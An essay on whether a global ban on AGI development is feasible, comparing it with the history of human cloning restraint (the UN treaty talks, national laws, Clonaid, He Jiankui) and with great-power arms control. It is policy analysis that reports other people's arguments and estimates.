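# Is a Global Ban on AGI Development Feasible? The Cases of Human Cloning and Great-Power Arms Control

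## What a ban on AGI development would have to achieve

A global ban on AGI development would be an international agreement under which states forbid anyone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. No such agreement exists. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a late-2025 public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) then set out what the treaty might look like. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

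Supporters of a ban fear that AGI would escape human control. Many opponents reply that rival powers would never obey a ban. Someone who expects AGI to be beneficial can still ask whether a ban would work, because that question is separate from whether a ban is wise.

### AGI and superintelligence

No definition of AGI is generally accepted, and the proposed ones differ widely. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, each worth 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If a ban used this definition, a system with full marks in nine abilities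 and zero in memory storage would score 90% and still not count as AGI, however good it was at mathematics or at designing its own successor.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) sets a much higher standard. Full AGI must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, learn new skills, and work without supervision. No human being meets that standard. Aguirre also mentions a leaked contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI by the money it would bring in, $100 billion. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not really general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. A ban tied to the abilities of an educated adult would take effect well before one tied to Aguirre's standard, possibly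 years before, and a government that wanted to continue development would have a strong reason to argue for the higher standard.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Aguirre describes it as, at minimum, a large number of AGIs, each more capable than any expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating well. (Since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" more broadly, as its name for all AI.) In practice, a ban on superintelligence tends to become a ban on AGI too. Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent superintelligence, but their agreement would stop development before anyone had an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might develop superintelligence very quickly.

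AI at the end of 2026 is close enough to these lines that their wording matters. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that public models succeed half the time on checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Models lag on work that requires judgment; METR staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR also estimated that capabilities at Anthropic, which makes Claude, are advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research.

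### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical structure made up mostly of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. To train the network, the developer gives it a passage of text, scores its prediction of what comes next, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. The training data runs to terabytes and includes, by Aguirre's account, a large fraction of all the good text people have ever written.

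The developer then trains the model further by having people compare its answers and adjusting the weights to make the kind they prefer more likely. The developer also trains it on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result and reward success. Finally, the developer connects the model to tools so that it can act as an agent, searching the web, editing documents or running programs.

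AI development requires data, algorithms and chips. People can copy data and algorithms, but few companies can make the relevant chips. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML builds. This is why there is interest in controlling AI through its hardware.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Aguirre put the leading models of early 2025 at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and calculated that all of humanity, doing one sum every five seconds without rest, would need around a billion years to match it. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would take over 300 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, while ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days. Training a frontier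 model in a reasonable time therefore requires thousands of expensive chips that use a lot of power, which gives inspectors something to look for.

Training compute is only a proxy for danger, though. Better algorithms or data can produce the same capability with fewer operations. Models also become more capable when they use more computation to work through a problem before answering, which a limit on training compute does not restrict. Aguirre estimated that o3, an OpenAI model announced in late 2024, probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question in one reasoning test.

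### Ban, pause and pacing

A ban forbids development until a stated condition is met. The conditions in the 2025 statement were "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement set no date, and Scher and colleagues think the wait could last decades.

A pause halts development for a limited time. One example is Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. As the economist Gan (2026) outlines it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

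Pacing slows development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and said that Anthropic would try 14 days as an experiment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

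In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) likened pacing to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car. The comparison may well be right about the danger, but pacing is much easier to agree to than a ban. A leading country can slow down without losing its lead, while a ban makes it give up that lead, as Scher and colleagues concede about their own proposal.

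National measures are likewise easier to achieve than global ones, but they leave other countries free to build AGI. The United States could make building AGI a crime, and everyone there could obey, but someone could still build it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause, but without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

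Gan's model gives a somewhat longer figure for the American case. It assumes that a follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries. Absorption closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to absorb, so it slows down. In the model, a rival that starts six months behind takes twelve months to catch up. The inputs are illustrative, and the real number could be quite different, but both estimates are far shorter than the decades a ban might have to last. Lifland, who thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary.

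### Three questions about feasibility

People who call a ban infeasible can mean at least three things: that states would never agree to it, that states could not check one another's compliance, or that the agreement would break down as the technology got cheaper. People often answer an argument about one of these claims with an argument about another.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both powers. Even if they are right, the two governments may not agree to it, because governments do not always make the rational choice. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. MIRI responds that many policies lack political will until a crisis or a change in public opinion creates it, sometimes quickly. That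 is true of some policies, but it does not help predict which ones.

Checking matters because a promise to stop is worth little if the other side might be secretly continuing. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. On this view, the two governments need evidence rather than trust, and the quality of that evidence depends on technical matters such as whether an inspector can tell what a data centre is doing.

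Durability gets less attention than the other two, and it may be the hardest. Gan shows why with a model of a pause between two countries, in which training stops but the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. If the country that is behind secretly breaks the pause, it reaches the frozen frontier sooner the longer it has waited, because it has more chips to use. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months if the country starts when the pause begins, but 5.74 months if it starts two years later.

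If one country cheats, the other needs time to notice and respond. As the available time shrinks, the other country has to pay for more intensive monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the example, this happens when the available time falls below 6.89 months, at about month 19 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about month 32, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. These dates follow from assumed numbers and are not forecasts, but the mechanism is more general, and an agreement can fail this way even if nobody has cheated and neither government has changed its mind.

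Better algorithms have the same effect, since each improvement lowers the number of chips that a secret project needs. MIRI's draft therefore restricts large training runs and also some research into training methods and more efficient chips. These research limits should slow the process Gan describes, but they would make the treaty much more intrusive.

### The case for and the case against

Those who think a ban could work usually start with precedents. Aguirre points out that governments have already limited nuclear technology, space weapons, human bioengineering and eugenics. Supporters often cite human cloning, a powerful technique that they say the world chose not to pursue, although someone could have profited from it. They add that AGI needs huge investment, rare skills and chips from a handful of suppliers, and that governments can withhold any of these. A ban on AGI would still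 allow other AI, and Aguirre thinks that "Tool AI", capable systems that stay under human control, could deliver most of what people want, such as new medicines. If an uncontrollable superintelligence would threaten every country, each also has a selfish reason to prevent it, provided the others do the same.

Opponents argue that great powers do not give up decisive advantages, and that a ban would let whoever cheats get ahead. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. A ban would end his company's main business, but that does not make the argument wrong, and supporters of a ban accept much of it. Aguirre writes that nations privately see AGI as a possible military revolution on the scale of nuclear weapons, and that companies see a chance at a large share of the world's $100 trillion in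 annual output. With so much to gain, a government might sign a ban, keep working in secret, and gain an advantage over every country that complied. A ban that some countries secretly broke could therefore be worse than no ban, even for people who fear AGI.

The cloning example supports the first argument only if AGI resembles cloning in the ways that made restraint possible. If governments come to see AGI mainly as a weapon, the history of arms control between rivals is the better guide.

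### The parts of a ban

A ban that could survive the second argument needs six parts. The first is a definition that lets officials tell a forbidden project from a permitted one before the forbidden project succeeds. The second is a motive to comply, so each government must expect to do better by keeping the ban than by cheating. The third is control of leaks, because stolen model weights or published methods could take a violator most of the way to AGI. The fourth is detection of secret work early enough for others to act, and the fifth is enforcement that makes the violator stop, or at least lose more than it gains. The sixth is the political agreement itself, above all between Washington and Beijing. Diplomats might well begin with the agreement, but the terms they can safely sign depend on the other five parts.

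## How human cloning has been restrained

No treaty forbids human cloning worldwide, and the United States has never passed a federal law against it, so it is not quite the precedent that supporters of an AGI ban describe. Still, nobody seems to have cloned a person. Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, found no scientific evidence that anyone has. Lin also calls the practice "globally banned or restricted", which suggests a more complete ban than exists.

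Reproductive cloning means making a cloned embryo and bringing it to birth. Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, means making one only for stem cells or study. Both start with the same laboratory procedure. Almost all governments oppose reproductive cloning, but they disagree about research cloning, and that disagreement is the main reason there is no treaty.

### How nuclear transfer works

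Normally an embryo forms when a sperm joins an egg and each contributes half the genes. In nuclear transfer, scientists instead remove the egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its DNA, and fuse the egg with an ordinary body cell from the animal they want to copy. In Dolly's case they used electricity to fuse the two and chemical signals to start development, as *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning* explains. If all goes well, the egg divides as though a sperm had fertilised it. Within about a week it becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells. The outer layer will form most of the placenta, and a clump of cells inside will form the body. Researchers who want stem cells take them from the inner clump. To produce a live animal, they have to transfer the embryo to a surrogate mother.

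The result is roughly an identical twin of the donor, born years later. It has the donor's genes, apart from a little DNA from the egg, but none of the donor's memories.

Most cloning attempts fail because a body cell's genes are in the wrong state. A skin cell carries the same genes as an embryo, but chemical tags on its DNA keep many of them switched off. The egg has to reset those tags quickly and usually does so imperfectly.

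Dolly, a sheep born in Scotland on 5 July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. According to the University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly*, the cell came from the mammary gland of a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe, and the egg came from a Scottish Blackface ewe, as did the surrogate's breed. Griffin, then assistant director of the Roslin Institute, where Dolly was born, wrote that the team made 277 reconstructed eggs. Only 29 developed well enough to implant, and one of those became a lamb.

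Cloning monkeys from body cells took another two decades. In January 2018 a Shanghai laboratory announced two cloned long-tailed macaques. It had placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogates and obtained six pregnancies, according to Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018). The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Meet Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, the First Monkey Clones* (2018) reports that both survivors came from the cells of a fetus, and that the clones made from adult cells lived only a few hours. Cloning a living human adult would require adult cells. The procedure also takes a lot of skill, and the scientist who performed it had practised for three years.

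Rhesus monkeys were even harder to clone. In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first tried the method that had worked on the earlier macaques. They transferred 484 embryos into 96 surrogates, of which 22 became pregnant. One monkey was born alive, and it died within a day. Compared with embryos made by injecting sperm into eggs, the clones had abnormal placentas and had lost some of the tags that normally distinguish a mother's copy of a gene from a father's.

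The team's solution was to give the clone a different placenta. They removed the inner clump of cells from a normally fertilised embryo, kept its outer layer, and put the inner clump from a cloned embryo inside. They made 113 cloned embryos and transferred 11 of the rebuilt ones to seven surrogates. One healthy male was born, and he was more than two years old when the team wrote up the work.

| Clones | Embryos implanted in surrogates | Live births | Survived the first day | Source |
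|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep (Dolly), born 1996 | 29 | 1 | 1 | Griffin |
| Long-tailed macaques, 2018, fetal cells | 79 | 2 | 2 | Axios |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method | 484 | 1 | 0 | Liao and colleagues |
| Rhesus monkeys, replaced placenta | 11 | 1 | 1 | Liao and colleagues |

Nobody knows what the rates would be in humans. The early part of the procedure does work, since a team in Oregon led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov cloned human embryos in 2013 and took stem cells from them. If the later stages went as they did for the rhesus monkeys under the standard method, a clinic could recruit 96 women and end up with 22 pregnancies and one dead baby. The newer method looks better, but the evidence for it is only one healthy monkey, and using it in humans would mean taking apart a normal embryo for each clone.

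### Why there is no treaty

France and Germany asked the United Nations in 2001 to negotiate a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Both had already banned research cloning at home, but they left it out of the proposal because they thought a treaty that covered it could never win the necessary consensus, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*. (The Center is a Californian group that campaigns for tighter control of human genetic technology.) They hoped to reach agreement on reproductive cloning first and return to research cloning later.

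The United States, Spain and the Vatican wanted to ban both reproductive and research cloning. A treaty that bans only reproductive cloning is hard to accept for people who believe an embryo is a human life, because laboratories could still create embryos as long as they never let one be born. By early 2002 the American government was lobbying other delegations against the French–German plan, and by that autumn about 40 countries wanted the treaty to ban research cloning too, which was enough to block consensus. Early in 2003 the German parliament told Germany's diplomats to change their position.

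On the other side, Britain, China, Singapore and Sweden were uncomfortable with a complete ban. Belgium went further and proposed a text that explicitly approved research cloning. Compromises failed all year because each was too permissive for one camp, too strict for the other, or both.

On 6 November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee passed an Iranian motion to suspend the cloning treaty talks until 2005. The vote was 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions and 17 countries absent, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). China, India and Japan voted to suspend the talks. So did most European countries, even though most of them banned research cloning themselves.

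A one-vote change would probably not have produced a cloning treaty. If the motion had failed, talks would have opened on a treaty against both kinds of cloning, and countries that wanted to do cloning research would very likely have refused to sign.

In November 2004 the committee gave up on a treaty and settled for a nonbinding declaration, which it approved in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The declaration calls on governments to outlaw human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government can read "inasmuch as" to mean that all human cloning conflicts with dignity, or that only some of it does.

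In the speeches that followed, summarised in the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), many countries condemned reproductive cloning and then explained why they had voted against the text. China said it had always opposed reproductive cloning but could not accept wording that might also cover therapeutic cloning. Norway banned both kinds but voted no because it saw no merit in a non-binding declaration. France and Germany had started the process together, but France voted no and Germany voted yes, though Germany's representative said it was not a day to celebrate. Singapore's representative complained that opponents of medical research had hijacked the unanimity against reproductive cloning.

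The full Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* gives the vote as 84 in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining, with 36 absent. The Center for Genetics and Society gives 87 in favour and 33 absent. Both sets of figures add up to 191, so the Center must be counting three countries as supporters that the UN counted as absent. Britain's delegate said the declaration would not affect his country's position.

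UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, then tried for several years to revive the idea. According to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017), a UNESCO working group recommended a binding convention in 2008, reversed itself in 2009, and recommended one again in 2010. By then Germany and Brazil were content with things as they were, and one committee member asked them why a convention was premature in 2010 if it had been timely in 2001. UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011. Its member states became more supportive of a ban in 2015, but Langlois found no practical progress afterwards.

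### Laws, money and careers

The closest thing to a binding international ban is a protocol of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. It forbids any attempt to create a human being with the same nuclear genes as another, living or dead. By Langlois's count in 2017, 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified it. The protocol does not define "human being", and so avoids the argument that blocked the UN treaty. When the Netherlands signed, it stated that it takes the term to mean someone who has been born, an interpretation that does not prohibit research cloning. Other governments can interpret the ban more strictly.

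Otherwise, cloning is governed by national law. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed thirty countries and found no two with identical rules. Twenty-three had passed national legislation. Every country either prohibited reproductive cloning or had no law or guideline on it. Seventeen did not allow research cloning, and up to thirteen may have allowed it. Some of the bans were temporary. Israel's was to last five years, and Russia's was a moratorium.

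Several laws had gaps because legislators had written them before Dolly. Britain's 1990 act on embryo research defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Cloning doesn't involve fertilisation, so it was unclear whether the act applied to cloned embryos. Parliament separately banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and Britain's highest court later decided that the 1990 act had covered cloned embryos. Research cloning is legal in Britain, but only with a licence, so the regulator knows who is doing it. Canada avoided the problem with a broader definition, which covers any embryo manipulated so that all its chromosomes come from a single person, whatever the method. Langlois notes that most countries' laws name nuclear transfer specifically and so don't cover newer techniques.

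The Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2003, which papers sometimes cite as a federal ban, never became law. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* gives the history. The House of Representatives passed a ban on both reproductive and research cloning in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and passed it again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a bill to ban only reproductive cloning, by 213 votes to 204. Republicans generally wanted to ban both kinds and Democrats generally wanted to protect research, so Congress, like the UN, got stuck on whether to ban research cloning too.

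The United States has no federal statute banning human cloning, and state laws vary. In 1998, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told research review boards that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. According to The New Atlantis, nothing further came of the letter. When the magazine surveyed the states in the mid-2010s, seven banned all human cloning, ten banned only reproductive cloning, and more than half had no law on the subject, including Oregon, where Mitalipov worked.

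Congress has been much more willing to restrict funding. Since the mid-1990s it has barred federal funding for creating human embryos for research, by cloning or otherwise. This does not bind privately funded laboratories, but funding rules can still limit who uses the results of work funded elsewhere. Mitalipov's laboratory paid women up to $5,000 for their eggs. California forbids such payments in research, so publicly funded laboratories there could not use the stem cells from the experiment. Research on animals faced no comparable limit. Between 1991 and 2004, the National Institutes of Health gave more than three dozen grants for work related to cloning monkeys and other primates, which helped develop the technique that the government refused to fund in humans.

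China is now stricter on paper than the United States. Ministerial rules from 2003 prohibited reproductive cloning but allowed research cloning. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant a cloned or gene-edited human embryo in a person or an animal. The maximum sentence is three years in prison if the circumstances are serious and seven if especially serious.

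Scientists also police one another. The International Society for Stem Cell Research prohibits reproductive cloning in its guidelines, and reputable journals require evidence of ethical approval before they publish experiments on people. Someone who cloned a baby would struggle to publish the result and could expect to lose a university post and any grants. These penalties are serious for anyone who wants an academic career but matter much less to other people.

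### Clonaid, He Jiankui and R3 Bio

Clonaid, a company of that sort, belonged to the Raëlians, a religious movement which teaches that extraterrestrials created humanity and that cloning is a path to eternal life. In December 2002 its head, the chemist Brigitte Boisselier, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. A journalist arranged for independent experts to compare the child's DNA with her mother's, which would have settled the matter. He called off the tests in early January because nobody would give the experts access to the family, and he said the claim might be a hoax. Clonaid never produced any evidence, and the claim was almost certainly false. But the company apparently did want to clone someone, and neither the law nor public disgust had discouraged it.

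He Jiankui is the more worrying case, although he did not clone anyone. He was a biophysicist in Shenzhen who announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. China's 2003 rules already forbade implanting such embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty. Several foreign scientists had known about the plan and did not stop it. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. By then a third edited child had been born.

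The norm He Jiankui broke was strong by the usual measures. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found 96 with relevant policies. Seventy-five of these prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it. His punishment may have deterred imitators, and it led China to write a criminal law against the practice, but it came after the births. Unlike Clonaid, he had a technique that worked well enough to try.

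The third test is recent and ambiguous. R3 Bio, a start-up in Richmond, California, said in March 2026 that it had raised money to develop monkey "organ sacks", bodies without brains that could replace laboratory animals. *MIT Technology Review* then reported that its founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones" of people as spare bodies. The company told the magazine that allegations of intent to create human clones were "categorically false" (Tangermann, *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*). A co-founder added that the team reserved the right to hold "hypothetical futuristic discussions" on the subject.

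According to its website, the company works with microscopic structures in cell culture, not with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) points out that this statement does not address whether the press coverage is accurate, but the denial to the magazine was explicit. Nobody has accused the company of making a cloned human embryo, and California law forbids reproductive cloning. At most, then, some people have discussed the idea with investors.

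### Why there are no known clones

Thirty years after Dolly, there are at least four possible reasons why nobody has presented a cloned child: the law, stigma, the danger of the procedure and a lack of customers. ("Presented" matters. A clone would look like any other baby unless someone compared its DNA with the donor's. On the monkey figures, though, a secret project would probably need dozens of surrogates, and it is hard to keep that many people quiet.)

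Something other than law must be holding human cloning back, because no trade in it has appeared even though many places, including much of the United States, have had no law against it. Patients do travel for other treatments that are forbidden at home. One is "three-person IVF", which resembles cloning in technique. Doctors transfer the nucleus of one woman's egg into another woman's egg, usually so that a child does not inherit certain diseases. The United States prohibits it, but the Center for Genetics and Society reported in November 2026, citing an investigation by the news site STAT, that clinics in countries without regulation now offer it routinely.

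Stigma better explains the behaviour of the people who could clone a person. The few teams able to clone a monkey have reputations to lose. But stigma has to deter every one of them, since a single defector is enough, and He Jiankui's case shows that a well-trained scientist may convince himself that he will be admired. Stigma probably works best in combination with difficulty. No one has had both the skill and the willingness to clone a person; the Raëlians, for example, were willing but lacked the skill. If the procedure were easier, many more people would have both.

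The danger is the best documented of the four. Until a few years ago, no rhesus monkey cloned from a body cell had lived more than a day, and Liao and colleagues put the live birth rate at 1–3% for most mammals. Breeders can tolerate that in animals, and pet owners already pay companies to clone their dogs, but it would be catastrophic for women and babies. The danger also supports the law and the stigma. Langlois notes that supporters and opponents of human cloning mostly agree that trying it now would be unethical because it is unsafe, and the FDA said it would refuse permission for the same reason. A safe method would therefore remove the objection that nearly everyone shares and leave arguments about dignity and identity, which people disagree about.

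It is not obvious who the customers for human cloning would be. Most infertile couples can use IVF, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary. A clone of a dead child would be a different child. Armies and industries would have little use for clones, who would take eighteen years to grow up. There has always been some interest in cloning, but it has been marginal. Soon after Dolly, for example, a physicist wanted to open a cloning clinic.

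Research cloning suggests how much demand matters. In the early 2000s many people wanted it. California's voters committed $3 billion to stem cell research, including cloning, Hwang Woo-suk's team in South Korea faked its results, and several governments preferred no treaty to one that might forbid the work. Then, in 2006 and 2007, researchers found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. Much of the field moved to the new method, and interest in research cloning declined because of this substitute, not because of any law. By the time Mitalipov made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, fewer people needed them.

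On this evidence, the danger of cloning seems to have done the most to prevent cloned children, followed by weak demand. Law and stigma made attempts rarer and more expensive, and deterred reputable funders. This ranking is a judgement that could easily be wrong, because all four factors have been present since 1997 and nobody has seen what happens when one is missing.

That may change. If laboratories learn to clone monkeys about as reliably as clinics produce IVF babies, the danger will mostly disappear while the other three remain. A run of human attempts soon afterwards would mean that danger had been the real barrier. If no attempts followed, even in countries without a ban, the explanation would have to be stigma or weak demand. Enquiries at fertility clinics in those countries would help to tell which, since many requests that doctors refused would point to stigma and few requests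 would point to weak demand. To test the effect of the law, a country would have to legalise reproductive cloning or let a ban lapse, as Israel's was designed to do unless legislators renewed it. Investor interest in spare bodies for the old and rich is also worth watching, because that market would be very different from babies for the infertile and possibly much larger.

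## Whether the cloning precedent applies to AGI

The best-known version of the cloning argument comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement on superintelligence. In an October 2025 interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he said people obviously don't build every technology that offers a lot of profit and power. He argued that anyone who could make a million improved copies of a person would earn a fortune, but scientists and the public discussed cloning in the 1970s and found it disgusting. It became heavily stigmatised and was eventually banned, he said, and we don't meet human clones on the street today.

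A year earlier, at a technology conference in Lisbon, Tegmark had used cloning to answer a different objection, that a ban on AGI would deprive the world of AI's benefits. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, he asked the audience to imagine someone claiming that biotechnology, including human cloning, must stay completely unregulated or there would be no more vaccines, a claim nobody would believe. Tegmark thinks companies could likewise keep building AI that cures diseases while the law forbade AGI.

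Aguirre also includes cloning among the technologies that humanity has chosen not to pursue. Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, argues more broadly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the world pursues very few of the technologies it could, and that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She counts cloning as a valuable technology that countries have barely touched "without explicit coordination". She thinks coordination need not involve a treaty, just as almost nobody eats sand because almost nobody wants to.

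The history of cloning fits Grace's version better than Tegmark's. In the 1970s nobody could clone a mammal from an adult's cell, so there was no profitable technology to give up. Since then, danger and weak demand have probably done more to prevent cloned children than disgust or bans have. Making the million copies would also have required about a million pregnancies.

Tegmark's argument against inevitability is stronger. For *the myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf went through old issues of the technology magazine *WIRED* and found its writers calling human cloning inevitable from 1997 to 2002. A February 2001 cover story predicted that someone would clone a human within twelve months. One biotechnology executive told the magazine that someone had surely done so already, because cloning was "too bloody easy". Richard Seed, the physicist who wanted to open a cloning clinic, wrote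 that if he didn't do it, someone else would. Tegmark says the heads of AI companies now tell him much the same in private.

Karpf also explains why the predictions failed. A secret cloning project would have needed a whole laboratory to deceive its university and risk its members' careers, and private investors rarely pay for basic research with such uncertain results. These obstacles hardly exist for AGI, which companies are working on openly with investors' money.

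### Barnett's reply

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, points out that several well-funded firms are already trying hard to build AGI, and he doubts that this was ever true of human cloning. The cloning record supports this, since the people who announced attempts were mostly on the fringes of science. He also guesses that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, while training an AGI might eventually cost about $1 million. After that, anyone with the hardware could run copies. The $1 million figure is speculation about future technology, but whatever training costs, a successful developer could run as many copies as its chips allow, while a successful cloning attempt produces one baby.

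Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, concede that cloning looks like "a genuine counterexample" to their view that nobody can stop a technology for long. But they note that cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They argue that bans fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. This explains why many countries restrained nuclear power, which has substitutes such as coal and gas, while several built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute.

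Some of their other examples are weaker. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from being copied abroad in the early nineteenth century, and the United States failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. But both technologies already existed. Stopping people from copying an invention is usually harder than stopping the invention, because the copier knows that it works and can often get hold of the design. (The authors also have an interest in the conclusion. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.)

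In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that nobody could prove the rule wrong, because if people don't build something, a believer can decide afterwards that it was never decisively important. This is a fair criticism of how Barnett and his colleagues read history, but it applies much less to what they say about AGI. Companies and governments already expect large and fairly quick gains from AGI, so the rule predicts in advance that a ban will fail.

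Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that debates like this one are philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change more than about the technologies themselves. They are partly right, but a closer comparison of cloning and AGI can still settle part of the argument.

### Cloning and AGI compared

| | Human cloning | AGI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Few obvious customers, slow returns | Very large expected sales | Degree |
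| Military value | Almost none | Possibly decisive | Breaks the analogy |
| Steps short of the forbidden result | Stem cells, which researchers learned to make another way | Each better model is useful and sells | Breaks the analogy |
| Capable actors | A few laboratories | A few companies, and more as costs fall | Degree |
| Money already committed | Little | More than $1 trillion in planned spending | Degree |
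| Visibility of a violation | Many surrogates would know, but a clone looks like any baby | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not | Degree |
| Who is harmed | The women and babies involved | Possibly everyone, after one violation | Breaks the analogy |
| Moral disgust | Quick and widespread | Weak, though many people are afraid | Degree |

Much more money is at stake in AGI than in human cloning. In 2024 Aguirre cited a Goldman Sachs report that companies would spend more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure within a few years, and compared this with about $300 billion in current dollars for the Apollo programme. A ban would hurt investors, employees and suppliers, who would lobby against it. No comparable group lobbied for cloned children. Still, governments do sometimes destroy profitable businesses, and a stronger lobby makes that harder but doesn't make it a different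 kind of problem.

Military value is a problem for the comparison with cloning. Aguirre, who supports a ban, points out in a footnote that armies probably could have raised cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, but chose not to without anyone preventing them. He writes that "the track record isn't great" for stopping major powers from developing something they strongly want. The lack of clone armies is evidence of how states treat a weapon they don't want, so it is little help in predicting how the great powers will treat AGI if they want it, as they increasingly appear to.

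Cloning also has a clear physical line between research and reproduction, which is the transfer of the embryo into a womb. A laboratory that makes stem cells can get everything it wants without crossing that line into prohibited work. AI has no obvious equivalent. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated Tegmark in late 2025 on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He described a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than anyone, and speeds up AI research, all without endangering humanity. He expected such a system by about 2030 and feared that a ban would forbid it.

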